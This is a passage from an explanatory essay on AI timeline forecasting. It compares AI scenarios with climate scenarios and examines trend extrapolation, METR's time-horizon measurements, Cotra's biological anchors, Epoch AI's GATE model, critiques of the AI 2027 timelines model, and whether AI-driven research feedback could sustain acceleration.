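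They still give no probabilities, because assigning them would require choices and subjective judgments that researchers don't widely share. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. They have therefore set an unstated minimum probability and partly ranked the scenarios by likelihood.

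Other researchers set different limits on which scenarios are plausible. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which describes a fast climate model, also treats SSP3-7.0 as implausible without a major policy reversal. In 2019, Hausfather placed that scenario near the middle of the no-policy range.

When the new set of scenarios appeared, President Trump treated RCP8.5 as a failed forecast, posting that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) answer that it was never a likely outcome, but that the world has also made real progress. Treating RCP8.5 as a forecast can exaggerate that progress. Warming by 2100 is 1.7°C lower in the new "Medium" scenario than under RCP8.5, but only about 0.7°C lower than the average of the older no-policy scenarios. Hausfather and his colleagues consider that average a much better guess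 at where the world was heading.

Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025), in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, think investors need probabilities because an asset's price depends on its expected earnings. They estimate these probabilities in two ways. One starts from economists' views on the best climate policy and adjusts for how far governments have fallen short of such advice. The other spreads probability as evenly as possible within a few limits, such as the assumption that the world is very unlikely to spend more of its income on cutting emissions than it now spends on health care. The results are similar, with median warming of about 2.75°C by 2100 and a 35% to 40% chance of more than 3°C. This agreement gives only limited support to the estimates, because both methods use the same spending limits and the same model of the climate and economy.

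### How far the comparison with AI goes

Readers of AI scenarios can mistake one scenario for the default, as readers of RCP8.5 did. A busy official could easily read the OECD's "Progress Continues" scenario this way, and a warning in the text may not prevent it. Including several scenarios with unchanged policies would help, so that none becomes "business as usual" just because it is the only one.

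AI scenarios go out of date much faster than climate scenarios. RCP8.5 was in use for about fifteen years before its successor was dropped from the main set, whereas the OECD's stall scenario was out of date for software tasks by the month it appeared. Planners therefore need to review AI scenarios more often, but they can also test them sooner.

The comparison is weakest for probabilities within a scenario. Once climate scientists assume a path for emissions, they can use physics and temperature records to estimate the warming. For the "Medium" scenario, Hausfather and colleagues report 841 runs of a simple climate model, with median warming of 2.8°C in 2100 and a 90% range of 2.1°C to 3.7°C. No comparable model can take a path for AI spending and calculate the chance that most office work is automated by 2045. Researchers also lack a measure of AI progress as stable as tonnes of carbon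 dioxide, because leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best systems within two years.

Hedging may also be harder for AI than for climate. Using energy more efficiently helps in many climate futures, and some AI policies, such as better monitoring of what systems can do, are similarly useful. But others involve trade-offs. A government that slows AI development to reduce danger may lose benefits or fall behind its rivals, and one that speeds it up may have less time to make systems safe. A government can't fully protect against both outcomes, so it needs at least a rough idea of which is more likely. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power, investment and the effect of scale on AI performance useful evidence, but mainly for near-term decisions.

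## How far ahead can trends be extended?

To extend a trend, a forecaster measures something that has been changing steadily, fits a curve and reads off a later value. She doesn't need a list of possible futures or a theory of what causes progress. For example, chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades by 1989, and people who extended that trend predicted almost exactly when one would beat the human world champion, which happened in 1997.

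In 2013, MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, discussed the chess forecast and concluded that a similar forecast of AGI would need a measure that meets two conditions. Progress on it has to be predictable, and reaching some level on it has to reliably mean that AGI has arrived. Chess met both conditions, the second because the event being forecast was a program playing better than the champion. MIRI knew of no such measure for AGI.

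### Exponentials, experience curves and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same percentage in every period:

$$y_t = y_0e^{\mu t}.$$

Exponential growth at a constant rate $\mu$ is a straight line with slope $\mu$ on a logarithmic scale, and the doubling time is $\ln 2/\mu$. The best-known example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. For falling costs, $\mu$ is negative.

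Wright's law, from a 1936 paper on the cost of aeroplanes, relates cost to experience instead of time. Each time the total number of units ever produced doubles, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage. Suppose the fall is 20% and total production doubles every two years. Costs then fall by about 10.6% a year, which is an exponential trend. If demand weakens and production doubles only every four years, costs fall by about 5.4% a year, but someone extending the earlier trend would still expect 10.6%.

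While production grows steadily, the two laws fit the data about equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares their forecasts and finds that they usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. The choice between them matters more for AI if investment stops growing, because a trend based only on time would continue regardless. Forecasters try to account for this with models that include causes such as investment.

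Growth can also follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off at a ceiling $L$. The most common version is the logistic curve:

$$y_t = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}},$$

where $t_0$ is the date at which it reaches half the ceiling. Well before that date, it is almost identical to the exponential $Le^{k(t-t_0)}$. The gap between the two is easy to calculate. When the S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, it is 1% below the exponential. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below, and at half the ceiling it is half as high.

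If a trend follows an S-curve, a forecaster whose measurements are often wrong by 10% can't distinguish it from an exponential until it has passed about a tenth of its ceiling. The S-curve then reaches its halfway point in the time the exponential takes to double a little over three times. If the exponential doubles every three months, the forecaster has less than ten months' warning.

Early data contain almost no information about an S-curve's ceiling, because small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of it. METR makes this point in its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when explaining why it fits an exponential to AI progress. METR also says it has seen no slowdown. That is a good reason to expect the trend to continue for a while, but an S-curve far from its ceiling would show no slowdown either.

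Some trends have a known upper limit. Solar energy grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, while the world's total energy use grew by about 2.6%. In an appendix to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond extended both trends and found that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. About five years later, on the same trends, solar would supply more energy than the world uses. Solar's growth has to slow before then, but the growth figures don't show when. Farmer and Lafond had much weaker evidence for this extrapolation than they had about costs. They gave no error estimate for it and warned that production tends to stray from exponential growth.

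### How quickly the error grows

Farmer and Lafond's main aim was to work out how wrong a forecast of a technology's cost is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of the cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Every year the log cost changes by the trend $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The cost doesn't tend to return to its old path after a shock, so shocks accumulate.

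The forecaster doesn't know $\mu$, so she estimates it as the average change over the last $m$ years, $\hat\mu$. Her forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is today's value plus $\hat\mu\tau$, and her error is

$$\tau(\mu-\hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i.$$

The first part comes from getting the slope wrong. An average of $m$ independent shocks has variance $\sigma^2/m$, and multiplying the mistake by $\tau$ years multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$, which gives $\sigma^2\tau^2/m$. The second part is the sum of $\tau$ future shocks, with variance $\sigma^2\tau$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

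$$\text{error variance} = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The standard error is the square root of this:

| Years ahead | 10 years of data | 30 years of data | Slope known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05σ | 1.02σ | 1.00σ |
| 5 | 2.7σ | 2.4σ | 2.2σ |
| 10 | 4.5σ | 3.7σ | 3.2σ |
| 20 | 7.7σ | 5.8σ | 4.5σ |

The two parts of the error are equal when $\tau = m$. When the forecaster looks further ahead than her data go back, uncertainty about the slope adds more error than all the future shocks combined.

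Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. They began with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, many chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year for which they had data. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond explain this by assuming that good and bad years tend to come in runs. To allow for this, they added one parameter, shared by all technologies, and chose its value to match the errors, so the good fit that followed is partly a result of that choice. Forecasts more than eleven years ahead tended to predict slightly too much progress.

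The selection of technologies probably makes the method look better than it would have been at the time. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether its costs had clearly fallen. For example, they dropped nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which trends would continue.

Farmer and Lafond's method for extending trends estimates how likely different outcomes are, which a line on a chart doesn't. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, and the yearly changes in log price had a standard deviation of 0.15. Using 33 years of data ending in 2013, Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price would most likely keep falling at that rate, but gave about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. If each year's shock were independent of the others, the chance would be only about 1%.

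### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

A trend in AI ability must be measured in a unit that still makes sense when systems improve a thousandfold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. Their team at METR collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take about a second, and the longest take many hours.

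Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks while METR timed them, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Then AI agents, which are models with software that lets them run commands, tried each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability $p$ of success on a task of length $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

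When $t = h$, the probability is 50%, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

The horizon of OpenAI's models rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

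These tasks differ from most office work. A computer can score all of them, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that this is where reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding success, works best. The people METR timed also had no experience with the particular project. When METR's contractors tried to fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a 12-hour task might take an experienced employee between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

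Constant errors like this affect a long forecast less than a wrong slope does. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, which starts from a 39-minute horizon and a 218-day doubling time, halving the horizon delays the arrival of month-long tasks by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum user ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend with more uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

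### One target, several dates

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. The number of doublings between the two is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{2000}{12}\right) \approx 7.4.$$

The date at which AI reaches year-long tasks then depends on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks and published new estimates, which give these dates alongside the older ones:

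| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Years from 12 to 2,000 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 1.8 | late 2027 |
| Models since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 2.6 | late 2028 |
| Models since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 3.3 | mid-2029 |
| Models from 2019 to early 2025, old tasks | 207 days | 4.2 | spring 2030 |

The choice of data alone moves the date by more than two years. The two middle rows cover the same period, but changing the tasks lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. METR published the 89-day and 131-day figures before correcting a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so they are less exact than they look.

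The starting point is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Combining the upper end with the fastest trend and the lower end with the slowest gives dates from spring 2027 to the end of 2030.

A short window shows a change of pace sooner but contains fewer models. Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer record. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it was based on seven models. Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows, up to the 16 years they tested, gave smaller errors. This favours the slower trend unless there is a good reason to think the pace has changed permanently. One possible reason is that companies began training models specifically to act as agents, but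 Kwa and colleagues point out that this could be a one-time boost.

Doubling the time horizon may also not be equally hard at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Models had passed through the easier range by the end of 2024, so their growth within it may overstate how quickly horizons will lengthen from here. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which supports METR's method for longer tasks.

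Farmer and Lafond's results give a rough idea of how much error to expect. In their data, technologies that improve faster also have larger yearly shocks. The standard deviation of these shocks, σ, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in log cost. If time horizons behaved the same way, a 207-day doubling time would imply a σ of about 0.95. A four-year forecast based on six years of data would then have a standard error of 3.5 doublings, or about two years of progress at that rate. This is only an illustration, because it applies a relationship found in cost data to a measure of ability, and time horizons grow faster than anything in that data.

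By comparison, Kwa and colleagues' forecast of when AI would be able to do month-long tasks had an 80% interval about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. The same rough calculation would give an interval about five years wide. Their interval covers errors in measuring the past trend but not future changes in that trend, which they say account for most of their uncertainty.

### When the tests run out

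In May 2026, METR added a warning to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, including many that the model fails. The best models now complete so many of the longest tasks that their horizons are near or beyond the longest task lengths in the suite, where a few results can change the estimate greatly.

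Adding longer tasks takes many hours of human work. The human attempts used in the original study took 2,529 hours in total, and timing three people on one 2,000-hour task would take more than twice that. Researchers can instead estimate how long people would take, but then the forecast depends on those guesses.

Most benchmarks stop being informative sooner. Scores limited to between 0% and 100% must follow something like an S-curve, even if ability keeps growing exponentially. Near the top, differences between models depend on the last few questions, some of which may be faulty. Scores can also rise because the training data contains test questions, a problem that Sarma and colleagues say researchers have documented across widely used benchmarks.

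Forecasts and the tests used to check them can both go out of date quickly. One example is a separate measure of time horizons, which covers tasks that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers' median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same researchers report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. They can't be more exact because Astra solves nearly all their tasks.

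METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to the full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended and much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

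### Half the time is not dependable

An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails half of all 12-hour tasks. A firm that wants to hand over work without checking it needs a much higher success rate, and horizons shrink quickly as the required rate rises. In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. If its fitted curve held at higher success rates, its 95% horizon would be about five minutes. METR doesn't publish such figures because it would need many more short tasks to measure them reliably.

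Rerunning an agent on a task it has failed often doesn't help. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers, measured the same way, had a horizon of only about an hour and a half, though Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because the pay encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks.

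In the 2025 study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, a similar rate to the 50% horizon, so the higher standard mainly delays the date at which a given horizon is reached. For Opus 4.6, the tenfold gap between the two horizons is about 3.4 doublings, which takes ten months at 89 days per doubling and nearly two years at 207.

Ordinary work may not follow the same trend. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but improved on them at a similar rate to less messy ones. Ramez Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that horizons on real work are far below the benchmark trend, and that from June to October 2026 OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the trend.

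Naam's data are closer to the office-work future than METR's tasks are, but they cover only a few months. Staff also choose what to give their agents. If they hand over harder work as models improve, success rates could stay flat while ability rises. Nobody has yet tracked a fixed set of messy, real jobs for long enough to settle this.

### A trend that changed slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, which avoids some of the problems of using a single benchmark. Harder tests can still measure progress after models reach the top of easier ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Extending the earlier trend for two years from that date would have given a forecast about 14 points too low, or nearly a year's progress at the new pace.

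The pace may have changed again. METR spent eleven weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

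The evidence for this second change depends on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone also fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. Including unreleased models can also make progress look faster because they enter the data before their release, unless researchers treat older models the same way. If both changes are real, the slope between them lasted only eighteen months, barely long enough for a forecaster to estimate it.

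The index also fails the second of MIRI's conditions. A score of 180 doesn't correspond to any particular share of office work, so even a perfect forecast of the index wouldn't tell us when the office-work future would arrive. Time horizons are easier to interpret, but they don't tell us whether it will have arrived by 2045 either. If the horizon keeps doubling every 207 days, it will grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to more than 60 million working years at the start of 2045. Automating an office doesn't require AI that can do tasks that long, so by then either AI will have long passed the level required or the trend will have slowed. We can't tell which from the data so far.

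## Can a model of what drives AI progress give a date?

A causal model calculates AI progress from inputs such as spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms, so a forecaster can change any input and see how the predicted date changes. The most influential such models compare the computing power that advanced AI would need with the computing power that developers can afford.

### Biological anchors

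Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to make the future qualitatively different. She had in mind a model that could do almost everything remote workers do. Her forecast compares two quantities:

$$P(\text{arrival by } t) = P(\text{required compute} \le \text{available effective compute at } t).$$

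Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half as many operations, effective compute doubles without anyone buying a chip. The amount available in a given year is

$$\text{spending} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}.$$

Strictly speaking, this gives the date at which training becomes affordable. A company would still have to build the model.

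Nobody knows how much compute is required, so Cotra based her guesses on biology. One guess is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and another is the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. A third bases the model's size on the number of bytes in the human genome. She gave 65% of the weight to three other guesses, which assume a neural network about as computationally powerful as a brain. These differ in how long the model must run on each training example before getting feedback.

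Suppose, in round numbers, that the network performs $10^{16}$ operations per second and needs $10^{13}$ examples. Training takes $10^{29}$ FLOP if each example lasts one second, about $10^{34}$ if each lasts a day, and about $3 \times 10^{36}$ if each lasts a year. As a catch-all, Cotra also assigned a 10% probability to all her guesses being far too low.

Combining these guesses with her forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms gave a median date of 2052.

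### Which input matters most

Suppose developers have $10^{26}$ FLOP of effective compute in 2025, and that it grows tenfold every $T$ years. They reach a requirement of $10^r$ in the year

$$t = 2025 + T(r-26).$$

The table uses invented probabilities for the requirement:

| Requirement | Chance that this is enough | Date if compute grows tenfold a year | Date if it grows tenfold every two years |
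|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{28}$ | 10% | 2027 | 2029 |
| $10^{30}$ | 30% | 2029 | 2033 |
| $10^{32}$ | 50% | 2031 | 2037 |
| $10^{36}$ | 80% | 2035 | 2045 |

If compute grows tenfold a year, raising the requirement a millionfold, from $10^{30}$ to $10^{36}$, delays the date by six years. Halving the growth rate, to tenfold every two years, delays the date by four years for the lower requirement and ten for the higher one, so the growth rate matters more the further away the target is. A tenfold mistake about how much compute developers have today moves the date by only a year or two.

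### How the inputs turned out

Scott Alexander reviews Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared its inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Her biggest mistake was expecting the efficiency of algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. Epoch AI's figure is 200%, or a tripling. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

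Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, which measured how much compute researchers needed to match a 2012 image classifier. That amount had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image classifier had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

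The model originally gave a date of 2043, but Crox got 2030 from a later version using Epoch AI's growth rates. Alexander takes this as evidence that the method was sound and one input was wrong. But Crox could check only the available compute, because nobody can check the required compute until someone builds the AI in question. Alexander also points out that 2030 matches current opinion, but this is weak support because current opinion relies partly on the same trends.

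The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 2.5-fold a year, for the initial training of the largest models, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. If other compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the example above meets a requirement of $10^{36}$ in 2035 with the lower estimate and in 2031 with the higher one.

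Cotra's model used single values for some of these growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that this made the forecast overconfident. According to Alexander, the model put the chance of a date as early as today's median below 10%. Using a range of values for algorithmic progress would have raised that chance.

### Adding feedback

In 2023 Tom Davidson, who had earlier estimated AGI's chances from base rates, published a model that extends Cotra's. In his model, AI systems help with AI research before they can do all of it, and the resulting improvements in algorithms and chips make more capable systems affordable sooner. According to Alexander, this change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

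A simplified version shows why feedback matters most for distant targets. Suppose effective compute first takes a year to grow tenfold, and each further tenfold increase takes 20% less time than the one before. Four increases then take about 3 years instead of 4, and ten take about 4.5 years instead of 10. The gap between requirements of $10^{30}$ and $10^{36}$ shrinks from six years to about a year and a half. The date therefore depends less on the requirement, but it now also depends on how strong the feedback is and whether it lasts.

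Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models the economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises economic output, and some of that output is reinvested.

To link compute to automation, a user of the model chooses how much compute is needed to automate every task, and how far below that level AI begins to automate more than it does today. Epoch AI, following Davidson, calls this distance the "FLOP gap". Between the two levels, the share of automated tasks rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Suppose AI already does 10% of tasks and full automation takes $10^{36}$ FLOP. With a gap of six orders of magnitude, AI can do 55% of tasks at $10^{33}$ FLOP. With a gap of three, it can still do only 10% at that point, but the share then rises twice as much with each tenfold increase in compute.

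*GATE* also includes reasons for progress to slow. Chip factories take about two years to build, so quickly doubling investment buys less than twice as many chips. About 30% of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and algorithms become harder to improve as they approach their theoretical limits.

However, the model assumes that a single planner chooses investment to benefit consumers over the long run. Companies and governments may invest much more or much less than such a planner would. Epoch AI presents *GATE* as a way to explore scenarios, and the dates it produces depend on the compute requirement the user enters. Entering $10^{36}$ shows what follows from that requirement, but provides no new evidence that the requirement is right.

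### Replacing the brain with time horizons

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, also builds timelines models. Its current model forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's original version used METR's time horizons instead of brain comparisons to set the effective compute required.

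This lets researchers measure how far today's systems are from the target, but someone still has to choose the target. According to Alexander, the project guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to speed up its own development substantially. Going from three weeks of work to three months takes about two doublings, or between six and fourteen months at the growth rates METR has reported, so the choice of target matters less than in Cotra's model.

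The model the project published with AI 2027 in 2025 drew much harsher criticism. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes under that name, objected most to its use of curves on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each one after it takes 10% less time. The total time for $n$ doublings is

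$$5 + 5(0.9) + 5(0.9)^2 + \cdots = 50\,(1-0.9^n) \text{ months}.$$

Ten doublings take 33 months and twenty take 44, compared with 50 and 100 months at a constant pace. The total never reaches 50 months, however many doublings the target requires. A forecaster who started from a horizon a thousand times shorter would need about ten more doublings, but would get a date only 11 months later. The date therefore depends largely on the shape of the curve and hardly at all on the data.

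Some acceleration is plausible, because someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings could be easier. But this doesn't show whether each doubling should take 10% or 2% less time than the one before, or when the acceleration should begin. titotal also argued that the curves fitted past data poorly and that the model left out uncertainty about inputs that strongly affect the result.

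The project had improved the model shortly before the critique appeared, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied. The project replied that its model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others find mistakes and build something better. titotal objected most to "people taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". Defenders asked what better model people should use, since anyone planning a career around AI has to assume something about timing.

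Both sides have a point. An explicit model is easier to correct than an intuition, as the critique itself shows. But a simulation can make a guess look like a measurement, and even the best available model may not be accurate enough for the decisions people base on it.

### How the dates have moved

The dates below are medians, but they refer to different events:

| Forecast | Event | Median date |
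|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Training transformative AI becomes affordable | 2052 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | 2043 |
| Crox, 2025, using Davidson's model | AGI | 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, early 2026 | AI fully automates coding | 2029 |
| Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, early 2026 | AI fully automates coding | early 2030s |

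In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) explains why she revised her forecast. She had come to think that AI could transform the world once it automated most AI research, because it could then help automate everything else. That is a lower bar than doing almost all remote work. She also thought developers could reach it by training on short tasks, which takes much less compute. AI had also continued to improve with scale, faster than forecasters expected on some benchmarks.

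She also found that she had underestimated the compute a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the growth rate in her original model, correcting this moves the forecast date less than two years earlier. Changing her mind about what AI needed to be able to do had a larger effect on the forecast.

Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She calculated that, to justify this change, what she had learned had to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Her new cumulative probability rose by 15 percentage points between 2036 and 2040, but by only 10 points over the whole of the 2040s. Some readers thought this slowdown was too sudden. Cotra replied that companies can't keep increasing spending so quickly forever, so compute would grow by a smaller proportion in each further year without transformative AI.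 But nobody can be confident that spending will slow down around 2040.

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts again in mid-2026. By then, time horizons had become hard to measure for the best models, and the project also considered how much AI speeds up work and how much revenue it earns. The new evidence moved the project's forecasts slightly earlier and made its forecasters somewhat more confident in them.

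All but the last of these revisions were large compared with the differences between the models. Cotra changed her median by more than a decade after two years of thought, and adding feedback changed Davidson's by about as much. When each forecast appeared, readers should have expected it to change.

### When compute isn't the limit

Epoch AI describes Cotra's framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck. If something else is scarcer, AI could arrive long after the necessary compute becomes affordable. For example, developers might run out of suitable training data, a constraint that *GATE* leaves out, or they might have enough compute but not know how to use it.

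The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that comparisons with the brain help much in estimating how much compute AI needs. He expected someone to discover a new approach before the 2050s that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander answers that no such approach has appeared and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. Still, Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. His argument required only that some approach, existing or new, would succeed sooner, and the existing approach improved faster than Cotra had forecast.

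A 2022 discovery about training exposed a problem with using the brain to forecast AI progress. Researchers found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. Better training methods should make transformative AI arrive sooner, but in Cotra's framework this discovery counted as a reason to expect it later. Her forecasting model fixed the size of the network by comparison with a brain, and a network of that size now appeared to need more data.

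Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for limiting the range of reasonable dates. The model supports this more modest claim better than it supports a median of 2052. If even a high estimate of the computing power required becomes affordable this century, someone who is certain that AI is centuries away needs to explain what else will hold it back. The limit on how early AI could arrive is much weaker, because a cheaper method could always bring the date forward.

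Governments could also intervene. Cotra didn't model events that would halt normal AI research, so her forecast is conditional on none occurring. One reader pointed out that compute is unusually easy to regulate, because advanced chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. If compute matters as much as the model assumes, governments could slow AI down by restricting compute. Competition between countries might stop them, but we can't predict that from a model of costs and algorithms.

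### Is the feedback strong enough?

Davidson's model and the AI Futures models both depend on AI speeding up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if developers add no more people or chips.

Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency and $R$ research effort, which includes work by AI. In a simple version of their model, efficiency grows at the rate

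$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

A positive $\beta$ means that improvements get harder to find. But better algorithms also make AI more capable, which adds to research effort. If $R$ rises in proportion to $A^k$, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda k-\beta}$. It rises over time if $\lambda k > \beta$ and falls if $\lambda k < \beta$.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ from past growth. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of about 1. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a gain in efficiency must therefore raise research effort by a larger percentage. A gain of about 15% raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point, so each extra point must raise research effort by more than 15%.

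They compare this threshold with survey answers from Anthropic engineers, who said AI had made them about four times as productive. Models had risen 16 points on the index since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9% per point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$), which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

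The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from people's own impressions. Engineers' work is also only part of research, so total research effort would have risen by less. Both problems weaken the case for a self-sustaining acceleration.

The threshold is just as uncertain, though. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold each year, the highest estimate they list, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If research effort has been growing faster than they assume, the threshold rises. Effort may well be growing faster now, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a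 substantial acceleration.

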